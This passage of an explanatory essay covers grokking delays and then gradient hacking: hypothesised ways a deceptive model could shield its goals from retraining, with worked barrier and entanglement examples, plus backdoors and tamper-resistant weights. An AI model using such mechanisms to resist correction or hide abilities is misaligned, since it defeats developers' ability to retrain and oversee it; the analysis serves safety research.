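Here β is the momentum setting, and the distances include only weight changes that leave the training predictions unchanged but alter predictions on other data. Without momentum, halving the distance in the three-weight example takes log(2)/0.0001 steps, or about 6,900. With β = 0.9, it would take about 690 steps if the optimiser adds weight decay to the gradient, as in L2 regularisation, but still about 6,900 if it shrinks the weights directly.

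Kim also measured the delay in networks learning modular addition and found it almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). Kim doesn't claim that the formula explains abrupt jumps, the learning of new features or grokking without weight decay.

The formula covers only one slow process, and others can take longer. In Nanda and colleagues' run, ηλ was 0.001, so a weight with no gradient would have halved in about 700 steps. To account for a delay of 10,000 steps, decay alone would have had to shrink some weights more than 20,000-fold. The delay probably depended instead on how quickly the new circuit grew, although Kim's theory also doesn't cover their optimiser, AdamW.

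Kim's formula gives an infinite delay when the weight decay λ is zero. But Gning and Dohmatob (2026) prove in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* that grokking can occur without weight decay. Their model has one faint feature that always indicates the right label and many noise features that match the training labels only by chance. The faint feature's coefficient is the product of two weights, u and v. The noise weights adjust quickly and can produce high training accuracy, while the faint feature takes roughly 1/ε time to learn, up to a constant factor, where ε is the feature's size.

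In one experiment with 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, the model reached 95% test accuracy late in training without weight decay, but never reached it with λ = 0.001. The model can make full use of the faint feature only if uv reaches 100, for example with u = v = 10, and weight decay penalises weights that large. In this model, decay favours memorising, so a smaller norm isn't always better. When the signal was ten times stronger, the model reached 95% at every decay strength shown, including λ = 0.001.

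The two results are compatible because the model has fitted its training data in a different sense in each. In Kim's analysis, the loss gradient no longer affects the directions that matter, so only decay can move the weights along them. In Gning and Dohmatob's experiment, training accuracy is high but the noise features cannot match all 400 labels exactly, so the loss is still above zero and its gradient slowly strengthens the faint feature.

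The same distinction may settle another disagreement. Boursier and colleagues write that, as far as they know, grokking in regression requires weight decay, whereas Kumar and colleagues report a case without it. The training loss there was low but not zero when the test loss fell.

Developers could tell the two mechanisms apart by changing the weight decay λ. If decay drives the drift, halving λ should double the delay, but if a weak loss gradient drives it, a small change to λ should make much less difference.

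### Delays in large language models

Grokking is hard to define for large language models, which usually see most of their training text only once. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for it in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once its loss became and stayed low, then matched groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions.

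In the study, the model memorised different groups of text at different times. Its performance on the matching questions improved later, at different times for different groups rather than in a single jump, and the delay was longer for text memorised later. During the delay, the training loss for those texts was flat, but their routes through the model's experts became more alike.

This evidence is suggestive but has weaknesses. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so some of the improvement may have come from fine-tuning. In single-pass training, the loss on a text can also become low before the model has trained on that text, which is closer to generalisation than to memorisation.

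In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise that study for using fine-tuning and lacking held-out data. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They divided the test sentences by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text.

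For five of the six grammatical patterns tested, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on the seen phrases before the unseen ones. Randomly dividing the phrases into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such large gaps. So generalisation can lag behind exposure in ordinary pretraining. But the models had trained for only 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens, and were presumably still far from fitting their data, so this delay isn't the long plateau of the original grokking experiments.

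### Predicting the jump

A flat test curve gives no warning that grokking is coming. According to *ILDR* (2026), the weight norm usually falls during or after the jump in test performance, too late to be much use as a warning. Other signals can come earlier, but how early depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) therefore reports false alarms alongside warning times, though its test set had only five runs that grokked and twelve that did not.

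*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) provides the most thorough test. Using 466 grokking runs, Howe built a forecaster from several internal measurements. On new runs with the same kind of training, it gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. Both this forecaster and one based on the weight norm alone failed when Howe changed the training in ways that held the norm fixed. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave thousands of steps of warning, but was prone to false alarms on other data.

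Howe had more success with induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They depend on a simpler component that attends to the previous token. In 30 small transformers that differed only in random seed, the appearance of this component predicted when each model would start copying repeated text, with a median warning of 975 steps. The best rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

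A fixed forecast of "about 975 steps later" failed when Howe changed the learning rate or batch size, but across 80 runs the warning came fairly consistently about 84% of the way to the change. The method also depends on knowing what the component is for. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself. The component then appeared in all ten models that had no way to learn copying, and each set off a false alarm. Requiring early signs of copying as well eliminated the false alarms.

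## Could a model shield part of itself from training?

Gradient hacking is a hypothesised behaviour in which a model acts to control how gradient descent updates it. In one form, called self-shielding, part of the model prevents training from changing that part's parameters. If models could do this, developers could no longer rely on further training to remove an unwanted goal, or on fine-tuning to reveal an ability that a model was hiding.

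### Hubinger's proposal

In *Gradient hacking* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes a model that has acquired an objective its developers did not intend, and that behaves well in training to keep it. The model checks whether its objective still meets some criterion and fails badly if it doesn't. Changing the objective while every other parameter stays fixed would trigger the failure. Since partial derivatives measure changes of this kind, Hubinger concludes that gradient descent would leave the objective as it is. He expects that gradient descent would probably remove the check if the model ever started failing, so the check is meant to protect the objective without ever triggering the failure.

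By late 2022 Hubinger no longer endorsed this example, but it is still a useful starting point. "Shielding" could mean any of four things:

- blocking, where training makes no change to the protected parameters
- cost, where changing them raises the loss, so that later updates push them back
- slowing, where they change, but more slowly than they otherwise would
- chance, where nothing protects them but training happens to leave them roughly as they were

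A shield that blocks, pushes back or slows also has parameters of its own, and training may change those.

EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021) treats the loss as a fixed function of the parameters, with the training data built in. In this framing, a model that shields part of itself doesn't modify its own loss, because its tendency to fail is a consequence of its parameters and the loss function already includes it. A shield has to be a place on that fixed function where some parameters stay put although the loss is lower elsewhere.

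### The first-order objection

Let θ be a parameter that encodes the objective, and θ* its current value. If the loss has a derivative at θ* and raising θ increases the loss to first order, then lowering θ must decrease it. A check therefore can't make the loss increase to first order in both directions, so Hubinger's threat can't work as he described it on a smooth loss.

A check can still make both directions worse to second order. Suppose ordinary training pressure lowers the loss by a for each unit that θ rises, and the check adds a smooth penalty:

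L = −aθ + (c/2)(θ − θ*)²

The penalty has zero slope at θ*, so the first update moves θ by ηa, as it would without the check. Once θ has moved, the penalty pushes back, and θ settles at a distance a/c from θ*. With a = 1 and c = 10, that distance is 0.1. The first-order objection is therefore right that a smooth check can't block the next update, but that doesn't mean many updates will carry θ far from θ*.

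### Ngo's three cases

In *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021), Richard Ngo considers a model that fails on purpose when it notices that training is changing one of its traits. The result depends on how the failure sets in.

If the model fails a little more as the trait changes, Ngo expects the trait to settle where the penalty for failing balances the benefit of changing. The smooth penalty above behaves this way. He adds that this lasts "until something else changes", and in the example, c changes. Because θ is 0.1 away from θ*, the gradient with respect to c is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, so gradient descent keeps lowering c. At a learning rate of 0.01, c halves in about 58,000 steps, which doubles the distance between θ and θ*.

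If the model fails suddenly at a threshold, the gradient points towards the threshold until a step crosses it. A true jump has no slope to push the trait back, so the trait would not bounce back and cross again, contrary to what Ngo expects. In the example, the slope for θ would be −a on both sides of the threshold, so gradient descent would cross it and keep going while the model failed.

A steep ramp behaves less predictably. Suppose the loss rises by 1 over a width of 0.001, and training moves θ toward the ramp in steps of 0.01. About one time in ten, a step lands on the ramp, where the slope is about 1,000, and the next update moves θ back by about 10. Otherwise, the step passes over the ramp and θ keeps moving in the same direction.

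The parameters that set the size of the failure have no gradient until the model starts failing. After that, training can shrink them. A threat that the model hasn't carried out is safe from gradient descent only because it contributes nothing to the gradient, which also means it can't influence the update.

The third case is a model trained by reinforcement learning that fails at random, with a probability that rises as the trait changes. Training uses only the rewards the model receives, so Ngo argues that the threat makes no difference until the first failure. Suppose the probability of failure is 0.001 and rises by 0.01 per unit of θ, and a failure lowers the reward by 100. The average push against the change is 100 × 0.01 = 1, enough to balance a pressure of a = 1. With the score-function estimator, this push is 1,000 in about one episode in a thousand and zero in the rest. On average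 this works like gradual failure, but gradient clipping can remove most of the push. Clipping each episode's push at 1 cuts the average to about 0.001, so θ keeps moving until failures become common.

Ngo concludes that a purely hypothetical commitment to fail won't protect a trait. If the model repeatedly carries out the commitment, training should weaken either the commitment or the model's ability to notice changes in itself. He thinks weakening them might still be difficult if the model is intelligent and determined, because many slightly different versions of it might agree that failing was a good idea.

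### When only drift pushes on the objective

Hubinger replied that he was most worried about a deceptive model with a near-perfect loss. Such a model already does what training rewards, so the loss doesn't push against its objective. It only has to resist random drift and the general tendencies of the training method, and Hubinger thinks gradual failure "just straightforwardly works" against these.

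The smooth penalty supports him. Suppose a is 0 and minibatch noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects the gradient for θ. With a learning rate of 0.01 and no penalty, θ drifts by about 1 over 10,000 steps. With c = 10, θ typically stays within a few hundredths of θ*. These small displacements still make c fall, but c takes well over a million steps to halve.

Ngo doubted that near-perfect loss matters much in practice, because real-world tasks are too complex for a perfect score and developers can keep setting harder ones. Weight decay is another problem, because it would shrink c even if θ never moved. Hubinger's reply also depends on there being noise to resist, and a model that fits every example almost perfectly may have very little.

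### A barrier with a kink

The first-order objection assumes that the loss has a derivative. A kink avoids it:

L = −aθ + K|θ − θ*|

If K is greater than a, moving θ up from θ* raises the loss by K − a per unit, and moving it down raises the loss by K + a per unit. The loss therefore rises to first order in both directions, as Hubinger's proposal requires. ReLU units can produce a kink like this.

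Now let training change K as well. The slope for K is |θ − θ*|, which is zero only when θ is exactly at θ*. With finite steps, θ overshoots and bounces. If a is small compared with K, it alternates between two points about ηK apart, on either side of θ*, so its average distance from θ* is ηK/2. Each step therefore lowers K by about

η × ηK/2 = η²K/2

At η = 0.01, K loses 0.005% per step and falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, in some 20,000 steps. The barrier fails when K reaches a. After that, θ moves away, and the growing distance makes K fall faster. When a is too large to ignore, the average distance is somewhat greater, which gives these times:

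| Starting value of K | Steps until the barrier fails, η = 0.01 | Steps until the barrier fails, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | 9,200 | 920,000 |
| 10a | 39,000 | 3.9 million |
| 100a | 85,000 | 8.5 million |

Making the barrier ten times as strong adds only about 46,000 steps at the higher learning rate, while dividing the learning rate by ten makes the barrier last a hundred times as long. With infinitely small steps, θ would stay at θ*, the slope for K would be zero, and the barrier would last forever. Shrinking the learning rate as 0.1, 0.1/2, 0.1/3 and so on, the standard remedy for bouncing, also preserves the barrier. If a is small, K then loses only about 1% of its value, however long training continues.

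Adam wears the barrier down much faster. The gradient for K is small but almost always positive, and Adam turns small, steady gradients into nearly full-sized steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, K would fall from 10 to 1 in roughly 1,000 steps.

A second kinked barrier could hold K in place, but its strength would wear down in the same way. If the second barrier started ten times as strong as the pressure on K, it would add roughly another 39,000 steps at η = 0.01 with plain gradient descent. However many barriers there are, nothing protects the strength of the outermost one.

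Training also wouldn't strengthen such a barrier. The slope of the loss with respect to K is never negative, so gradient descent never raises K. The barrier could be strong only if the weights that determine K also did something useful, or if they started out large.

The kink must also be at the same value of θ for every training example. Ordinary networks don't receive their own weights as input, so a model would have to infer its objective from its activations, which vary between examples. Suppose a = 1, K = 10 and the kinks are spread evenly within 0.1 of θ*. The average penalty is then smooth near θ*, and the loss has a positive slope in K even when θ isn't moving. At η = 0.01, the barrier fails after about 17,000 steps instead of 39,000. If the kinks are spread within 1 of θ*, it fails after about 1,700 steps.

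### Conjecture's five premises

Ngo's argument concerns deliberate failure. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post by the AI company Conjecture, argues more generally that a gradient hacker probably couldn't form or survive for long under an ideal form of gradient descent. The argument rests on five properties of gradient descent and on unsuccessful attempts to build small gradient hackers by hand, though Conjecture acknowledges that those attempts could have failed for lack of creativity.

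Gradient descent updates every parameter at once, each according to its own effect on the loss. From this, Conjecture infers that no part of a network can shield itself if it is differentiably connected to the rest. But a differentiable connection can still have a derivative of zero, so no gradient passes through it. This happens with a dead ReLU unit, or with two redundant copies of a mechanism when both are fully active.

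Second, each update follows the direction of steepest descent, which leaves no slack for the hacker to exploit. According to Conjecture, gradient descent will damage the hacker's internal workings, disrupt its inputs, weaken its outputs, and make the rest of the network less sensitive to it. These changes can all happen at once, but they may differ greatly in size. Suppose a harmful circuit has strength h = 10 and reaches the output through a connection p = 0.1, and the loss is ½(hp)². The slope for p is 10 and the slope for h is only 0.1. With small steps, p falls almost to zero while h falls only from 10 to 9.9995. Training has removed the harmful output but left the circuit almost intact. The circuit has no influence while disconnected, but its influence could return if later training strengthened p.

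The third property is that gradient descent has no memory, so a model can't trade a higher loss now for a lower one later. Plain gradient descent has this property, but momentum and Adam don't. Memory can work against a shield, because momentum keeps moving a parameter after its gradient drops to zero. At β = 0.9, after a period of steady gradients, it moves the parameter by the equivalent of nine more steps. But Adam's memory can also slow training, because Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. If a parameter has a steady gradient of 1 and one minibatch gives it a gradient of 1,000, then at the common decay rate of 0.999 the divisor jumps from 1 to about 32. Ordinary updates shrink to about a thirtieth of their usual size and take several thousand steps to recover. The spike itself moves the parameter about as far as 30 ordinary steps, so a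 model would need to control the spike's direction to use it as a shield. Gradient clipping would remove most of the effect.

The last two properties Conjecture lists are that gradient descent uses only first derivatives and that these describe infinitely small changes. A tripwire or cliff a short distance away can't steer it away, because neither affects the gradient. The post predicts that gradient descent will trigger the tripwire and then optimise away the consequences. This answers Hubinger's unused threat well, but a barrier can also work by pushing back after a step has crossed it. The kinked barrier does this, as does the steep-walled valley until its walls wear down. Both are worn down by overshooting, which requires finite steps. Real training therefore destroys the kinked barrier, which Conjecture's ideal form of gradient descent would preserve indefinitely.

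### The exceptions Conjecture grants

Conjecture acknowledges that real training departs from the ideal in four ways that a gradient hacker might exploit. One is gradient clipping, which would slow the removal of very large weights. With a clipping limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent needs at least 100,000 steps to reduce a weight of 1,000 to zero. Weight decay is a good defence against this because it shrinks weights of any size by the same fraction.

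Minibatching is another obstacle. A hacker could raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others so that the gradients for its own weights cancel, but they cancel exactly only if every minibatch has the right mix of the two. Suppose the gradient for a weight is 1 on half of the examples and −1 on the rest, and each minibatch contains 128 random examples. With plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the weight drifts by about 0.09 over 10,000 steps. With Adam it drifts by about 1, because Adam divides by the size of the noise.

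The third exception is a region where the loss is very flat or badly scaled, so a hacker might survive an entire training run there. The post recommends optimisers that correct for curvature, and a commenter on *Thoughts on gradient hacking* also suggested Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the Hessian. Newton's method could backfire because it jumps to the point where the second-order approximation has zero slope, even if that point is a saddle. If two redundant copies had begun to weaken, a Newton step would restore them to full strength. Methods that treat negative curvature as positive don't have this problem, but no rescaling helps where the gradient is exactly zero.

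The last exception covers stop-gradients and places where the loss has no derivative, such as the kinked barrier. The barrier therefore doesn't refute the post, but it shows how much depends on the exception, and kinks are common in ReLU networks.

Conjecture expects that developers could spot all of these except the minibatch trick without understanding the network in detail, for example by inspecting the Hessian. But the Hessian wouldn't reveal the strength of a kinked barrier, because it doesn't capture kinks. A gradient that keeps changing sign would be a better clue.

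Conjecture's argument also assumes that the training examples come from a fixed source. A model whose outputs shape its later training data can influence its training in another way, which these arguments do not cover.

### Ways to block updates entirely

Gao and others tried to design a gradient hacker by hand, and *Obstacles to gradient hacking* describes the problems they ran into. In their design, an honest network does the intended task while a hidden network learns a second task. An enforcement mechanism spoils the honest network's answer whenever the hidden network does badly, so training can reduce the loss by improving the hidden network.

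However, training could also reduce the loss by disabling the enforcement mechanism or by making the second task trivial. The design has to protect both the mechanism and the definition of the task. Gao lists several ways to do so, each with a drawback:

| Protection | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Rely on structure that developers have fixed in the architecture | Works only in some architectures |
| Use a stop-gradient, a staircase or rounding | Cannot protect parts that must pass a gradient to the hidden network |
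| Make another component depend on the protected part | The other component may work better if the protected part changes |
| Multiply the protected part's output by zero | The protected part no longer affects anything |

The enforcement mechanism is the hardest part to protect, because the hidden network learns only from gradients that pass through that mechanism. Gao thinks the best option might be an attention layer, which passes a value on more strongly when two other vectors, the query and the key, match. The query could be the hidden network's answer, the key the correct answer to the second task, and the value the honest network's answer. But attention normally measures the match with a dot product, which can grow just because the vectors get longer, so the design needs an architecture that first scales both vectors to the same length.

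Gao also suggests that a model might exploit loss scaling by producing huge gradients in one place, causing the software to scale the loss down until small gradients elsewhere round to zero. This is a possible weakness of FP16 training, but much less of a concern with BF16. Nobody in the discussion produced a convincing gradient hacker or proved that none can exist.

A separate formal challenge asks for one or the other. It considers a network that receives its own weights as input and trains with a squared-error loss in infinitely small steps. To count as a gradient hacker, the network must meet three conditions:

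- Its weights are not the best available.
- Training returns to those weights from every nearby starting point.
- Some of the network's activations, averaged over the training data, equal the gradient.

An ordinary poor local minimum can meet the first two conditions. The third requires the network to compute its own gradient, which is meant to capture the idea that a gradient hacker can predict how training will change it. One reply proposed a network whose weights and biases are all zero. Its activations are zero, and so is its gradient if the training targets average zero. But that point is normally a saddle, so training that starts nearby moves away from it. The kinked barrier also fails. Nothing pushes K back to its original value, so training from different starting points ends with different values of K. The barrier also has no part that computes the gradient.

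Gradient descent would also not build a blocking shield if small changes to the shield's parameters had no effect on the loss. Weights can end up in a flat region by accident, as when a large step leaves a ReLU unit outputting zero on every input, but a useful shield would have to cover the right parameters while still letting the mechanism they control act. Even then, weight decay, new data or changes in earlier layers could undo it.

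### Slowing change by entangling it with other abilities

A shield could instead tie the objective to calculations that the model needs. Carlsmith, in *The goal-guarding hypothesis* (2023), cites an example from Xu. A model whose objective is the text "eat apples" could multiply numbers in its other calculations by the length of that text divided by 10. The text has ten characters, so the multiplier is 1. A change in the objective would change the multiplier and disrupt everything that uses it. (The example needs some refinement, since "eat grapes" also has ten characters.)

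Gradient descent can get around this by changing the other calculations at the same time. Let s be the multiplier, and suppose each of N calculations has a weight w and works properly when ws = 1. The loss is

L = −s + the sum of ½(ws − 1)² over the N calculations

Both s and every weight w start at 1. If s rose alone, all N calculations would go wrong. But once the first step has raised s slightly, every w has a gradient that lowers it, so the products stay close to 1 while s rises and the weights fall. Initially, s rises at 1/(N + 1) of the speed it would have without the other calculations, because the weights have to move too.

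With N = 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, s takes about 3,000 steps to rise from 1 to 2, compared with 100 steps without resistance. The resistance weakens as s rises, so s speeds up from about a hundredth of its unobstructed speed at the start to about a seventh when it reaches 2.

Training could plausibly produce this kind of slowing without the model planning it, since different abilities often use the same internal features. Training also favors keeping the entangled weights because they are useful, which a dedicated check is not. But entanglement doesn't hold the objective fixed, and updates that improve something else can move it.

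Carlsmith illustrates this with an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for money to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reward good stacking. Carlsmith thinks the altruist might well come to love bricks, because values and skills are not neatly separated. A model that performs well in training in order to keep its goals may face the same problem.

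### Surviving by chance

A goal may also survive because changing it would not lower the loss. Carlsmith discusses an objection from Katja Grace about models that behave well in training so that they can pursue their own goals later. A model that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make staples would behave the same way during training and so have the same loss. The gradient then would not push the model toward either goal over the other, and the goal may "float around".

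This is compatible with Hubinger's point about near-perfect loss, but it leads to a different prediction. If the model has a working check, drift away from the current goal raises the loss, and later updates reverse the drift. Without a check, nothing reverses it, so whether the goal survives depends on how long training lasts and how much noise and weight decay there is. At the AdamW settings in the earlier example, decay shrinks a weight with no gradient by only about 3% in 1,000 steps, so a short fine-tuning run could easily leave a goal intact even without a check. Finding the goal unchanged afterwards would therefore not be evidence of a shield.

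The claim that part of a model could survive training by chance is the easiest of the four to believe, because it requires no special mechanism and no shield that training could wear down. It is also the weakest, because such survival isn't reliable.

### Whether a model could do this deliberately

Any of this would count as gradient hacking in Hubinger's sense only if the model did it on purpose. Carlsmith notes that a model would need access to its own goals, a way to commit itself to failing, a check sensitive to even tiny changes, and a way to stop training from removing that check. He considers this "pretty hard" for models that are not wildly superhuman. Hubinger later reached a similar view, except for models that can edit their own weights or record commitments outside those weights.

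Gradient hacking is also hard to start. Ngo points out that when a model first starts to gradient hack, its weights are still close to those of a version that doesn't, so if hacking raises the loss, gradient descent can push them back. Redundant copies face the same problem. A commenter on *Thoughts on gradient hacking* asked why training would create a second copy that seemed useless. The reply was that both copies might begin as general reasoning systems that help with the task and only later turn to protecting themselves. Training then wouldn't need to favour a shield, but two separate systems would have to adopt compatible plans.

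In *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022), Ngo uses a weaker definition, under which a model is gradient hacking if it uses knowledge that the training algorithm lacks to influence its training in the medium term, even if the effect later disappears. He doubts that a model could create new local minima, because minima are rare when there are so many parameters. But a model might be able to influence the direction of training at a saddle point, where a small change can have a large effect.

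A tiny change in one parameter can determine which solution training reaches, as in the model that outputs ab with a target of 1. If a starts at 0.001 and b at −0.001, both shrink towards the saddle at zero. Raising the starting value of a by 0.00001 leads training to a = b = 1 instead, and lowering it by the same amount leads to a = b = −1. Both solutions have zero loss, so gradient descent stays at whichever one it reaches. A model that could make such a change would influence where training ended without protecting any parameter from being updated. It would still need to detect that it was near a saddle and determine which direction to move.

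Ngo also argues that a model's decision to interfere might persist after it first takes effect. If the decision comes from general reasoning that the model uses for many other things, training may change the parameters behind it only slowly, while the parameters the model is trying to steer change much more. In the entanglement example, general reasoning would be a multiplier with a very large N.

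*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) considers a model that tries to hide an ability from developers who fine-tune it on correct answers. Developers have tried to make models resist fine-tuning, and their results have often been easy to undo, even though they can choose the weights, the data and the optimiser. The task should be harder for a model, which has only its own computations to work with. According to the post, however, developers' methods may not be very good yet, and developers usually apply them after the main training run, whereas a gradient hacker might emerge earlier.

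## Weights built to resist training

Researchers have deliberately built weights that later training changes slowly or not at all. Most did so to demonstrate an attack or protect a safeguard, but their results also show which kinds of self-shielding are possible. The results don't show whether ordinary training would reach such weights, or whether a model could bring them about on purpose.

### A unit that closes after one use

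In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) built a ReLU unit that changes once during fine-tuning and then stays fixed. They wanted to show that someone who supplies a pretrained model could make it retain examples from another person's private data.

The unit outputs ReLU(w·x + b), with w and b set so that very few training examples activate it. Until one does, the unit gets no gradient. Suppose the example x̂ activates it, and let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output. The gradient is then δx̂ for w and δ for b, so after one step of SGD the pre-activation on any input x is

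(w·x + b) − ηδ(x̂·x + 1)

If this is zero or less for every input, the unit is dead and its weights get no further gradient. It is enough that x̂·x + 1 is positive for every x, which is true if all input values lie between 0 and 1, and that δ is positive and large enough.

For example, a unit with a single input, w = 1 and b = −0.9 activates only on inputs above 0.9. The learning rate is 0.01 and x̂ is 0.95.

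| δ | w after the step | b after the step | Inputs that still activate the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | −1.9 | None |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.91 | Above about 0.92 |
| −100 | 1.95 | 0.1 | All |

Feng and Tramèr make δ large by giving the unit's output a large weight. When the unit fires, its output outweighs the rest of the network, and the predicted class is effectively random. If the prediction is wrong, δ is positive and the unit closes. If it is correct, δ is negative and the unit opens wider, as in the last row, so later examples overwrite what it stored. δ is positive about 90% of the time with 10 classes and about 99.9% with 1,000.

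They tested the design on a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 256 hidden units per layer, 64 of which were built this way. After fine-tuning, most of the stored images were almost indistinguishable from the originals, so those weights had stayed essentially fixed after storing them. Some units failed because the gradient had the wrong sign. Others closed but stored a blend of two images, because both had activated them in the same minibatch.

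The design relies on SGD's updates being proportional to the gradient. Clipping the gradient to length 1 would lower the example unit's pre-activation at x = 1 only from 0.1 to 0.086, so closing the unit would take several examples. Adam also makes the update depend much less on the gradient's size. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a single nonzero gradient after a long run of zeros moves each parameter by about 0.0003 in total, however large that gradient is. The example unit would stay open, though a unit with thousands of inputs might still close, because the small changes add up.

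These units prove that SGD can leave chosen weights fixed for the rest of a run. But a closed unit outputs zero, so it preserves stored information but not a behaviour. Multiplying a protected part by zero, which Gao listed among the ways to block updates, has the same drawback. There is also no evident reason for ordinary training to produce such a unit, since the unit raises the loss whenever it fires. Gradient descent closes it for that reason, which removes its influence but leaves its weights in place. The attacker sets those weights in advance, so the network doesn't choose anything.

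### Steep weights with unchanged outputs

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune away its safeguards. Developers working on tamper resistance therefore look for weights on which harmful fine-tuning works slowly or not at all.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, do this by raising the curvature of the loss while leaving the model's outputs unchanged. A small example shows why this slows training. Let the loss be

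L = ½(uw − 1)² + ½(c − 1)²

and suppose u = w = 1, so that only c has anything left to learn. The sharpness is u² + w² = 2, so gradient descent is stable at learning rates below 1. At a learning rate of 0.5, the error in c halves at every step.

If w is instead 1,000 and u is 0.001, the product is still 1, but the sharpness is about a million, so the learning rate has to stay below 0.000002. At 0.000001, the error in c takes about 690,000 steps to halve. At the old rate of 0.5, a tiny error in u would grow about 500,000-fold in one step. Adam doesn't avoid the problem, because a step that moves both c and u by 0.001 changes the product by 1.

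In a real network, Rosati and colleagues enlarge the biggest singular values of a few weight matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its inputs. They also add layers that cancel the effect on the network's outputs. They prove a lower bound on the sharpness that generally rises with the enlarged singular values. They aim to make every learning rate either unstable or so low that the updates have no numerical effect, and they note that many language models learn nothing at rates below about 0.000001.

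The researchers tested the method, SpecDef, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from which another method had removed hazardous biology knowledge. They then fine-tuned the model to restore that knowledge and counted the steps until it scored above 60% on a multiple-choice test. If the model's perplexity doubled, they stopped the run and counted the defence as successful.

The comparison included several earlier methods. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that safeguards survive them. RepNoise makes the model's internal representations of harmful text resemble random noise. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

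| Defence | Steps at learning rate 0.000001 | Steps at 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Llama) | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not within 510 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not within 510 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | Not tested | Not within 510 | 126 |
| SpecDef, multiplier 10,000 | Collapsed at about 10 | Collapsed at about 10 | Collapsed at about 10 |

The first column shows how a defence can look durable when tested at a single learning rate. RepNoise and TAR both held through the whole test at the lowest rate, but at a rate ten times higher they held for only 30 and 66 steps. *Deep Ignorance* lasted longest of the earlier methods, but it uses a different pretrained model, so the comparison is rough.

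The models in the SpecDef runs collapsed rather than learning slowly. Before fine-tuning, the altered model scored within about a point of the original on general benchmarks. But the method also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and too small a multiplier can speed up harmful fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests at a learning rate of 0.000001, the unmodified model took 293 steps to reach the target. With a multiplier of 10,000, some runs reached it within about 20 steps because each update changed the outputs more. With a multiplier of one million, every run collapsed.

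Some weights resist ordinary fine-tuning even when the optimiser is unchanged. Training is unlikely to reach them at ordinary learning rates, because the instability near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, tends to hold sharpness down. A run would usually become unstable long before the loss around its weights was steep enough to make another run at the same rate fail. A run that ends at a very low learning rate could leave weights where the loss is too steep for a higher rate, but moderate instability often corrects itself. Collapse would also be a poor outcome for a model trying to preserve a goal, since it would damage the model and alert its developers.

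### The cost of undoing it

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their approach. Let M be the largest singular value among a network's weight matrices. Someone with enough knowledge can make the model about k times larger and so reduce this value to the k-th root of M, without changing what the model computes. If M is a million, making the model about three times larger reduces it to 100. The model's size grows only in proportion to k, while the defender has to raise M exponentially in k to offset the reduction.

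In a test on a language model with 360 million parameters, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about four times larger, and undoing a multiplier of ten million required one about ten times larger. This could deter people with little skill or computing power, but not a well-funded group.

The theorem covers resistance that comes from large singular values, which the earlier defences apparently don't rely on. Rosati and colleagues examined the defended models layer by layer and found that their singular values closely matched those of the original model, with none above about 15. In runs where RepNoise and two unlearning methods resisted training, the gradient became small and the loss stopped changing. The researchers suggest that these methods create regions that are flat for one particular loss, and found that this flatness was fragile. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out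 every form of tamper resistance, though the methods it leaves open have done badly in tests.

### Flatness buys time

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, aim for flatness and uneven curvature together. Flatness alone need not mean that little is left to learn. If the curvature is at least σ in every direction, the loss can exceed its minimum by as much as

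‖g‖² / (2σ)

With a gradient of length 0.01 and σ = 0.0001, that is 0.5. The gradient on a harmful task can therefore be tiny even when the model is far from having learned the task.

BECON computes a short step that would lower the loss on harmful data, then trains the model so that this step barely lowers it (the flatness part). It also tries to make the curvature more uneven (the curvature part). In one test, a user fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. With ordinary safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. The curvature part alone reduced this to 20.1%, the flatness part alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. The curvature part uses gradient sizes on small groups of examples as a stand-in for curvature, so its results are weak evidence about curvature itself.

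The harder test used only harmful data and let the attacker train for longer. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| Epochs | BECON: harmful answers | RepNoise: harmful answers | TAR: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 13.0% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 15.7% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 52.5% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

Raising the learning rate fivefold increased BECON's score after five epochs from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Making the first step ineffective protects the model against a short training run, but the slope of the loss can steepen as the weights move.

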